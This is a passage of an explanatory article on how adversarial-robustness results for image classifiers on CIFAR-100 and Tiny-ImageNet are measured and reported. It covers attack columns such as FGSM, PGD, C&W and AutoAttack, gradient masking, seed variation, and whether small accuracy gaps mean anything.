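# Reporting adversarial robustness on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet: attack columns, repeated runs and small accuracy differences

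## The datasets, the accuracy figures and the plus-minus sign

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. It is usually tested on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A faint, specially computed change can make a classifier mislabel a picture it had classified correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that computes it an attack.

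Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on the topic above 3,000. Many such papers propose a new way to train a classifier, and the evidence for the proposal is usually a table with one row for each training method and one column for each kind of test. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, prints these two rows for CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs:

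| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFGSM-AT | 60.74 | 39.46 | 32.86 | 26.57 |
| PGD-AT | 60.89 | 40.51 | 34.60 | 27.89 |

Each figure is the percentage of test images the model classifies correctly. The clean column is for unmodified images, and the other columns are for images under attack. FGSM changes the image in one step, PGD-10 changes it in ten, and AutoAttack runs four different attacks in turn. Some tables have more columns. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has nine columns of accuracy. Many authors also give a second number after each score, preceded by a plus-minus sign.

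### What the attacker may change

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would always win, so authors first fix the set of changes that count. This set is the threat model. Let $x$ be an image and $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds to its pixel values. In the commonest threat model the allowed changes are

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the size of the largest change to any single value in the image. Limiting it to $\varepsilon$ therefore allows every value to change by up to $\varepsilon$.

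Croce and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and the simpler CIFAR-10. Liu and Zhao's group use the same bound on Tiny-ImageNet as well. The denominator is 255 because image files store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software then rescales to lie between 0 and 1. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A 32×32-pixel colour image has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may shift all of them at once, each in its own direction. In the setting that Croce and colleagues study, the attacker also knows the whole model, including its weights.

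The bound is small so that the right answer stays the same. If a change could turn a picture of a wolf into one of a dog, the model would be correct to change its answer. Resistance to such small changes is only part of what people mean by robustness, and Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. A model with a good score may still fail when someone shifts the picture's colours or distorts its shapes.

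### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model chooses, $y$ for the correct class and $N$ for the number of test images. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is then a plain count:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Ideally a second column would give the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change in $\Delta$. Nobody can compute that share for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, and exact methods do not scale. Researchers run an attack instead. For each image the attack returns one change, $\delta_i$, and the authors count how many images the model still gets right:

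$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i]$$

This figure is an upper bound on the true share, because the failures an attack finds are certain and a better attack might find more. In Liu's PGD-AT row, the same model's score falls from 40.51 under FGSM to 34.60 under PGD-10 and 27.89 under AutoAttack, because each attack is better than the last at finding changes that fool the model.

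Other methods, called certification, prove a lower bound on robustness. Croce and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark because the bounds are often far below the real robustness, especially for models trained without certification.

### Adversarial training

Nearly all the methods in these tables are variants of adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images in place of clean ones or alongside them. Zhao and colleagues give the standard formula, which they credit to Madry and co-workers:

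$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $D$ for the source of the training images. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Inside the loss, $f_\theta$ stands for the model's numerical output, not just its chosen class. In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of those worst losses small.

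In practice the computer takes a batch of training images, commonly 128, and attacks each one using the model's current weights. It then computes the loss on the attacked images and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the weights have changed, the attack has to start again for the next batch. The inner maximum is as hard to find exactly as the true robust share, so training uses an approximation. Liu uses ten steps of size 2/255 for PGD-AT. NFGSM-AT, the other row in the table above, adds random noise to the image and then takes a single step. Training on CIFAR-100 takes 2.03 hours with NFGSM-AT and 10.34 hours with PGD-AT. Training times of this order are probably one reason why authors repeat their training only a few times, if at all.

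Training for robustness also lowers clean accuracy. Liu lists 95.1% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, after ordinary training. After standard PGD-AT, the figure is between 81% and 84%, depending on which training checkpoint is used. A reader who looks only at the attack columns can miss that one method loses more clean accuracy than another.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

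*Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how groups at MIT and New York University gathered millions of tiny colour images from the web. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton labelled two subsets of these images to make the CIFAR datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The classes fall into 20 groups of five, such as bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf.

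Tiny-ImageNet began as a challenge in CS231n, a computer-vision course at Stanford. On its *Course Project* page, the instructors offer the challenge to students who have no project idea of their own. Students sent their predictions for the test images to a server, and the instructors kept a class leaderboard. The dataset is a subset of ImageNet, the photograph collection from the 2012 ILSVRC competition, with images reduced to 64×64 pixels. It has 200 classes, each with 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images.

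A contest of this kind works only if the contestants cannot see the test labels, and Tiny ImageNet's makers released the test images without them. The documentation for Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet* class, part of a software library, repeats the makers' statement about this. In notebook.community's *TinyImageNet and Ensembles*, a copy of an exercise from the course, the instructors' own text also says that they provided labels for the training and validation images but withheld the test labels.

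Researchers therefore score their models on the 10,000 labelled validation images. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) and *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) both state this explicitly. A "test accuracy" on Tiny-ImageNet is usually accuracy on the dataset's validation set.

The difference matters because authors normally use a validation set to choose settings and decide which saved version of the model to keep. If they also use those images to score the model, the score overstates how well it performs. The 2020 paper avoids this by taking 50 images per class out of the training set to make a new validation set. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, likewise hold back 2,000 training images for choosing the model.

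| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Pixels | 32×32 | 32×32 | 64×64 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Labelled images for scoring | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

Both datasets are harder than CIFAR-10, and the table shows most of the reasons. Each class has a tenth as many training examples, and there are many more classes to choose from. The classes are also more alike. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) says CIFAR-100 is more challenging than CIFAR-10 because the distinctions between its classes are finer, and attributes the difficulty of Tiny-ImageNet to its number of classes and its loss of detail compared with full-size ImageNet. The same conditions help an attacker, who can succeed with any wrong class, because it is easier to make a model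 mistake a maple for an oak than a lorry for a frog.

Scores are therefore lower on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao trained many methods under common settings, using a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR sets and a closely related network on Tiny-ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, GAT scored 49.15% on CIFAR-10 and 22.06% on CIFAR-100, while FGSM-PCO scored 48.52% on CIFAR-10 and 11.24% on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PCO's clean accuracy fell much less between the same two datasets, from 84.69% to 59.67%.

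Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse when scores are low. Liu reports a gain of 14.02% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is a relative increase. Robust accuracy rose from 21.97% to 25.05%, or about 3.1 percentage points. On 10,000 images, that is a gain of about 308 images.

### Runs, seeds and the second number

Training the same network twice by the same method usually produces two slightly different models, because training involves chance. A random-number generator sets the initial weights, shuffles the images into batches, and picks the crops and mirror flips applied to each image. In many methods, it also picks the attack's starting point. The seed is the number that starts the generator. A run is one complete training with its evaluation.

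Authors who repeat a run change the seed. Pan and Yao, for example, use seeds 0, 1 and 2 for every method. In the 2020 paper on class selectivity, which has twenty runs for each setting, the seed also determines which training images go into the new validation set. The spread of those scores therefore includes variation from the split, which would be absent if the split were fixed.

Suppose there are $n$ runs with scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The mean is

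$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

The divisor is $n-1$ because the mean comes from the same few scores. Those scores lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of hundreds of runs, so dividing by $n$ would make the spread look too small. Some software divides by $n$, as NumPy does by default. With three runs, dividing by $n-1$ gives a standard deviation 22% larger than dividing by $n$.

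The standard error of the mean is smaller than either:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

It estimates how far the average of these runs is likely to lie from the average of a great many.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, list their runs one by one, so that anyone can redo the arithmetic. They trained a ResNet-18 five times on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, in which the commonest class has ten times as many training images as the rarest. These are the clean scores, with the working:

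| Run | Clean accuracy | Distance from mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.13 | −0.224 | 0.0502 |
| 2 | 46.57 | +0.216 | 0.0467 |
| 3 | 46.47 | +0.116 | 0.0135 |
| 4 | 46.59 | +0.236 | 0.0557 |
| 5 | 46.01 | −0.344 | 0.1183 |

The mean is 46.354, which rounds to 46.35, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.284. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.27, which matches the figure in the paper. Dividing by 5 instead would give 0.24. The standard error is 0.267 divided by the square root of 5, which is 0.12.

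An author could therefore print the same five runs as 46.35 ± 0.27, 46.35 ± 0.24 or 46.35 ± 0.12, and all three would be correct. A reader who does not know which formula was used cannot tell whether a small figure after the sign reflects a steady method or a formula that gives smaller values. As runs are added, the standard deviation settles near some value, because later runs vary as much as earlier ones. The standard error keeps shrinking, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Authors need to state whether they print the standard deviation or the standard error, and how many runs it is based on.

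Cho and colleagues also give scores under a 20-step PGD attack: 22.42, 22.23, 22.27, 22.12 and 22.52, with a mean of 22.31. They report a standard deviation of 0.15, while the formula gives 0.16 with $n-1$ and 0.14 with $n$, but a difference of 0.01 points doesn't matter here.

More importantly, their main table, which compares their method with seven others, uses the scores of run 1 alone instead of these averages. Run 1 had the second-best PGD result of the five. They argue that the small deviations show their improvements are not due to chance. That is reasonable for a lead of almost three points, such as the one over RoBal, an earlier method, under PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, their method leads AWP, another older method, by only 0.15 (18.73 against 18.58). They list no repeated AutoAttack scores for their own method and no repeated runs of AWP, so the deviations do little to show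 that this lead is not due to chance.

All five runs use the same method and settings, yet of the ten possible pairs, four differ by at least 0.2 points under PGD and six differ by at least that much in clean accuracy. If a table for ordinary CIFAR-100 gives one method 27.1 under AutoAttack and its rival 26.9, the gap is also 0.2 points, or 20 images out of 10,000. A gap that small is weak evidence that the first method is better.

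## What each attack column measures

The meaning of a 0.2-point gap also depends on the attack column, because each attack searches differently for a change to the image that makes the model misclassify it.

Nearly all the attacks use gradients. The gradient of the loss for an image has one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

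### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It produces the attacked image $x'$ in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The sign function turns every positive number into +1 and every negative number into −1, so each pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

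Suppose the loss changes linearly, and let $g_i$ be its gradient for pixel value $i$. A change $\delta$ then raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ has its own limit of $\pm\varepsilon$, so no attack within the bound can raise the loss more than one that sets every $\delta_i$ to $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. The increase is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This sum has 3,072 terms for a CIFAR image, so many small terms can add up to a large increase.

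Real networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient may point in another direction by the time the image has moved 8/255, and FGSM does not recompute it. The FGSM score is therefore usually the highest of the attack columns. It can also be badly misleading for models trained on single-step attacks. Such models sometimes suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they suddenly lose their resistance to multi-step attacks during training while their clean accuracy stays high.

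### PGD: steps, step size and restarts

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for both training and testing:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

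Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection, $\Pi$, moves any pixel value outside its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. If a red value is capped at 128 and a step takes it to 130, the projection sets it to 128. PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed range instead of from the clean image.

On a CIFAR-10 model, Mądry's group measured 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

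Labels such as PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-50 give the number of steps but not the step size. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses twenty steps, each 2.5 times the bound divided by the number of steps, or 1/255. Together these steps can move a pixel value by 20/255, as can the ten steps of 2/255 that Liu uses, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255. The twenty-step attack of Mądry and colleagues uses steps of 2/255, so its "PGD-20" is a different attack from Wu's.

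A restart repeats the attack from another random point, and an image then counts as robust only if it survives every attempt. Mądry's group varied both settings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a bound of 0.3:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 steps | 91.8 | 89.3 |

Increasing the number of starts from one to twenty lowered the score by 2.5 to 2.8 points. Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points and added much less computing time.

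The same group also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better changes than PGD does. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the choice of loss as two weaknesses that this experiment could not reveal. With a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, so a high number of steps is weak evidence of an attack's strength. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy for its own training method of 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

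### The two attacks called C&W

A column headed C&W or CW takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, but the attack behind it is usually different from the one they designed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that makes a network choose a particular wrong class, $t$. Their attack works on the logits, $z_i$, which are the network's raw scores for the classes. The network chooses the class with the highest logit. The attack minimises

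$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ 0\Big)$$

The first term is the size of the change, and the second falls to zero once class $t$ has the highest logit. The constant $c$ balances the two. If it is too small, the class never changes, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attack searches for a suitable value. When Carlini and Wagner compared possible loss functions, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 optimisation steps each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target class, compared with ten for PGD-10.

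The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a separate version for the l-infinity norm. This norm depends only on the largest single change, so ordinary gradient descent keeps alternating between two pixels, reducing the change to one while the change to the other grows. The l-infinity version instead penalises every change above a threshold. Whenever all the changes fall below the threshold, it lowers the threshold by a tenth and continues.

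The result for each image is a distance, the size of the smallest change found. Robust accuracy is the fraction of images whose distance is larger than $\varepsilon$.

Mądry's group kept only the loss function and optimised it with PGD inside a fixed bound. They labelled the result CW, and this is what most robustness tables now mean by C&W. Without a target class, the loss is

$$\text{margin loss} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

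It is positive exactly when a wrong class has overtaken the correct one. The ordinary PGD column uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log p_y,\qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy is less closely tied to the model's decision, especially when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, a model may give the correct class a probability of only 10% and still predict it, if the remaining 90% is spread thinly over the other 99 classes. The cross-entropy is then high (2.3) even though the attack has failed.

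Neither loss always gives the stronger attack. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 PGD steps with each loss on three CIFAR-100 models, and took the AutoAttack scores from the RobustBench leaderboard:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
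| Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) | 60.38 | 33.09 | 30.74 | 28.86 |
| Progressive Hardening | 62.82 | 26.18 | 26.69 | 24.57 |
| Adversarial training by Rice and co-workers | 53.83 | 20.47 | 20.17 | 18.95 |

A C&W column to the right of a PGD column is not necessarily the harder test. C&W's margin loss lowered the first score by 2.35 points and the third by 0.30, but on Progressive Hardening it was the weaker attack by 0.51 points.

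### How large logits make PGD fail

Suppose a four-class network gives an image the logits 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.0, and the first class is correct. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48, 1.22 and 0.37, which add up to 13.46. The correct class has probability 7.39/13.46 = 0.549, so the cross-entropy is 0.60. The margin loss is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5.

A third loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, comes from Croce and Hein:

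$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The symbols $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ stand for the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, DLR is −0.5/1.8 = −0.28.

Now multiply every logit by 100:

| | Original logits | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 | about 0.0000000000000000000002 |
| Margin loss | −0.5 | −50 |
| DLR | −0.28 | −0.28 |

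If the network multiplies its logits by 100 for every image, the order of the classes stays the same, and so does every decision. Exactly the same changes fool the network before and after, so its true robustness is unchanged. PGD may nevertheless give it a much higher score, because of the way the cross-entropy gradient is built:

$$\nabla_x\,\text{cross-entropy} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

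With the original logits, the four coefficients in front of the gradients are −0.45, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.03. After the multiplication, the first two are about $-2\times10^{-22}$ and $2\times10^{-22}$, and the others are far smaller. In exact arithmetic this would do no harm, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. But computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, and near 1 that format cannot represent differences much smaller than one ten-millionth. So $p_y$ is rounded to exactly 1, the first coefficient becomes 0, and the gradient loses the part that would lower the score of the correct class.

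The runner-up's coefficient is nonzero in this example because 32-bit floating point can represent a number as small as $10^{-22}$. If the factor is 240 instead of 100, the gap between the top two logits is 120, and $e^{-120}$ is too small for the format, so all the coefficients are zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the image from its starting point, and the image is counted as robust in the table.

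Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack in this way. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and co-workers. Almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger. Yu and colleagues measured 79.12% accuracy for this network under PGD with cross-entropy, slightly below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.07% with the margin loss.

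A training method can produce large logits as a by-product. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a constant during training but not afterwards. With a constant of 100, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. Earlier attacks failed because the gradients rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the margin loss, succeeded on every image.

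Multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies the gradient of the margin loss by 100 but doesn't change its sign. The value of the DLR loss stays the same. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme factor could in principle still mask the gradient of the margin loss. In their tests on models trained for the l-infinity threat model, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and at most 5 points better.

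Yu's group keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the top two. In the example, that gap is 0.5 before the multiplication and 50 after it. After the division, both sets of logits are 4.0, 3.0, 0.4 and −2.0, with a cross-entropy of 0.33. A refined version of the attack recalculates the best divisor before every step. On the AWP model, it lowered accuracy to 29.28% in 100 steps, where plain cross-entropy had stopped at 33.09%.

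Rescaling does not remove every kind of gradient masking. Some networks have outputs that jump as the image changes, and others add randomness that makes the gradient differ each time it is computed. An attack that needs no gradients is a useful check for both kinds of network.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that authors would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

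| Attack | Aim | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Nine wrong classes, one at a time | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. To save time, the software runs them in sequence and gives each one only the images that have survived so far.

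**APGD** is PGD with an automatic step size. The first step is twice the bound, or 16/255 under the usual threat model, so the attack can cross the whole allowed range at once. Each update also carries over part of the previous movement:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(u^{k+1}-x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\big)$$

Here $u^{k+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

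- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last review, and the step size did not change at that review.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far, so the search starts wide and narrows around the best point. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps and restarts. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy across all the models was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that was most often the best of the six.

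**Targeted DLR** replaces the strongest rival with a chosen wrong class, $t$:

$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The denominator must also change. If the target were the third-highest class, the old denominator would equal the numerator, and the loss would be −1 however the attack changed the input. With the new denominator, targeting the third class in the four-class example gives a loss of −1.8/2.4 = −0.75.

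The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 199 on Tiny-ImageNet. Only APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack are not limited to these nine classes.

Attacks that target one wrong class at a time work better than attacks that accept any mistake. On two CIFAR-100 models, Croce and Hein measured 31.66% and 20.25% accuracy under untargeted DLR with five restarts. Targeted DLR lowered accuracy to 28.48% and 18.98%.

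**FAB** searches for the smallest change that leads to a mistake, as the original Carlini-Wagner attack does, and succeeds if that change is within the bound. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat to find a nearby point on the other side. The untargeted version needs gradients for every class, which takes too much time and memory with 100 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and the target class.

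**Square Attack** makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. It uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

On the two CIFAR-100 models, one by Hendrycks and co-workers and the other by Rice and co-workers, the attacks gave these scores:

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
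|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 59.23 | 33.02 | 28.48 | 28.74 | 34.26 | 28.42 |
| Rice | 53.83 | 20.57 | 18.98 | 19.24 | 23.57 | 18.95 |

Targeted DLR alone caused nearly all the misclassifications that the four attacks found. The other three together fooled the first model on only six more images and the second on three more. They matter most for unusual models. One CIFAR-10 network with abrupt outputs still classified 32.34% of images correctly under targeted DLR, but only 20.44% under Square Attack.

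If an attack that doesn't use gradients beats those that do, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack show a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished. The warning was justified for the network with abrupt outputs, because 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered its score from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%.

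### Why every column is an upper bound

Let $R$ be the set of test images that no allowed change can make the model misclassify, and let $S_k$ be the set that survives attack $k$. An image in $R$ survives every attack, so $R$ lies inside each $S_k$ and also inside the set of images that survive all of them. Hence

$$\frac{|R|}{N} \;\le\; \frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap S_3\cap S_4|}{N} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{|S_k|}{N}$$

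The middle term is the AutoAttack score. Adding another attack can lower it or leave it alone, but never raise it.

The difference between two upper bounds does not limit the difference between the true values, so a method that scores slightly higher may be less robust. Suppose method A scores 27.2% and method B 26.9%. If the worst allowed changes would bring A down to 26.6% and B to 26.8%, then B is more robust, although A leads the table by 0.3 points.

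On well-behaved CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack is known to overstate robust accuracy only slightly. Among 49 models, Croce and Hein found one whose original paper had reported a lower score than AutoAttack's. That score was 0.03 points lower and took 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and colleagues list three leading CIFAR-10 models for which an additional attack lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.06 points. These figures reflect only what other attacks have found, and the overstatement may be larger on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where AutoAttack doesn't target most of the wrong classes.

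The excess is much larger in a PGD column. For the three CIFAR-100 models that Yu's group tested, PGD with cross-entropy gave accuracies 4.23, 1.61 and 1.52 points higher than AutoAttack did. Since the excess varies by more than two points across these models, a PGD lead of a few tenths is poor evidence of greater robustness, even if every run reproduces it.

### Why the columns are not independent

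A new method often leads its rivals slightly in several columns at once. These leads are not separate confirmations, because all the columns come from the same weights and the same test images. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack normally counts as an error in every attack column too. Most images that the model misclassifies under PGD-10 are also misclassified under PGD-20, which is nearly the same attack. A run that gets 30 more images right by luck is therefore likely to score higher in several columns.

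Wu and colleagues adversarially trained 6,466 small network designs on CIFAR-10 and computed rank correlations between the accuracy columns. A rank correlation of 1 means that two columns put the models in exactly the same order. FGSM and PGD accuracy had a correlation of 0.998, and even clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.985 with PGD accuracy. Such close agreement seems to require adversarial training, since the correlation between FGSM and PGD accuracy was only 0.487 in an earlier benchmark of networks trained on clean images.

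The columns' rankings agree partly because the designs vary widely, with FGSM accuracies from about 40% to 70%. Rankings of such different models can be almost identical in two columns, while models a few tenths of a point apart change order. The size of a lead can also differ between columns. In the results from Yu's group, AWP leads Progressive Hardening by 6.91 points under PGD with cross-entropy and by 4.29 under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found two CIFAR-10 models that scored 57.07% and 57.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 43.48% and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

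Extra attack columns are more useful for exposing a problem than for confirming a lead. If a method is ahead under PGD but level or behind under AutoAttack, its PGD lead probably comes from the model being hard to attack with cross-entropy loss.

### Which settings make two tables comparable

Liu's protocol is a typical one for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The attacks other than AutoAttack have these settings:

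| Column | Starting point | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Uniform random noise | 1 | 10/255 |
| PGD | Gaussian random noise | 10 | 2/255 |
| C&W | Gaussian random noise | 10 | 2/255 |

The FGSM step is larger than the bound because the attack begins with noise. Liu first shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, then takes the step of 10/255 and clips the total change to at most 8/255 in either direction. If the noise shifts a value by 5/255 against the direction of the step, the value ends only 5/255 from where it started. The average change in the direction of the step is 6.9/255, while the FGSM of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moves every value by the full 8/255. Two columns headed FGSM can therefore show different results for the same model.

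The C&W row has the same start, steps and step size as the PGD row, so this is the version that runs PGD on the margin loss. For AutoAttack, Liu lists APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The list does not specify whether DLR is targeted, and papers should state this. On the two CIFAR-100 models above, the targeted version of APGD with DLR gave scores 3.18 and 1.27 points lower.

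For a PGD or C&W column, a reader needs to know the bound, the loss, the number and size of the steps, the starting point, the number of restarts, and whether the attack keeps the best point it finds or only the last one. Yu's group keep the strongest adversarial example from the whole run, whereas basic PGD returns the point after the final step. For AutoAttack, a reader needs only the version and any changes to the standard settings, because the rest is fixed.

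Every column also needs the number of test images, since some authors attack only a subset. The bound can also differ slightly, as some papers use 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Croce and Hein separately list the models tested at 0.031.

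## How published tables and the public leaderboard report results

To judge a lead of a few tenths of a point, a reader needs to know the attack settings, how many times the authors trained each model, how much its scores varied, how they chose the checkpoint and where they got the scores of rival methods. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much of this they report. They are a small, non-random sample, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

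Zhao and colleagues propose DDG, a form of single-step adversarial training. It allows larger changes to training images that the model classifies with high confidence and smaller changes to the rest. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, present A3, a small module that sits inside a network and rescales its internal signals. PIAT comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. After each pass through the training data, it blends the new weights with those from earlier passes. (Their first author is not the Liu who compared NFGSM-AT with PGD-AT.)

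*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* introduces $l^p$-FGSM, which adjusts the norm of the training attack to each image. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces C²R, a method for dataset distillation, which replaces a training set with a few synthetic images per class.

| Method | Attacks | Runs | Deviation | Checkpoint | Scores of rivals |
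|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDG | PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps of 2/255, C&W, AutoAttack and three more; bound 8/255 | Unstated | None | Highest PGD-10 score, and the last | Retrained under common settings |
| A3 | FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps of 0.8/255, C&W, AutoAttack; bound 8/255 | Unstated | None | Unstated | Official code, recommended settings |
| PIAT | PGD-20, C&W, AutoAttack; bound 8/255 | Unstated | None | Highest PGD-20 score, and the last | Apparently retrained |
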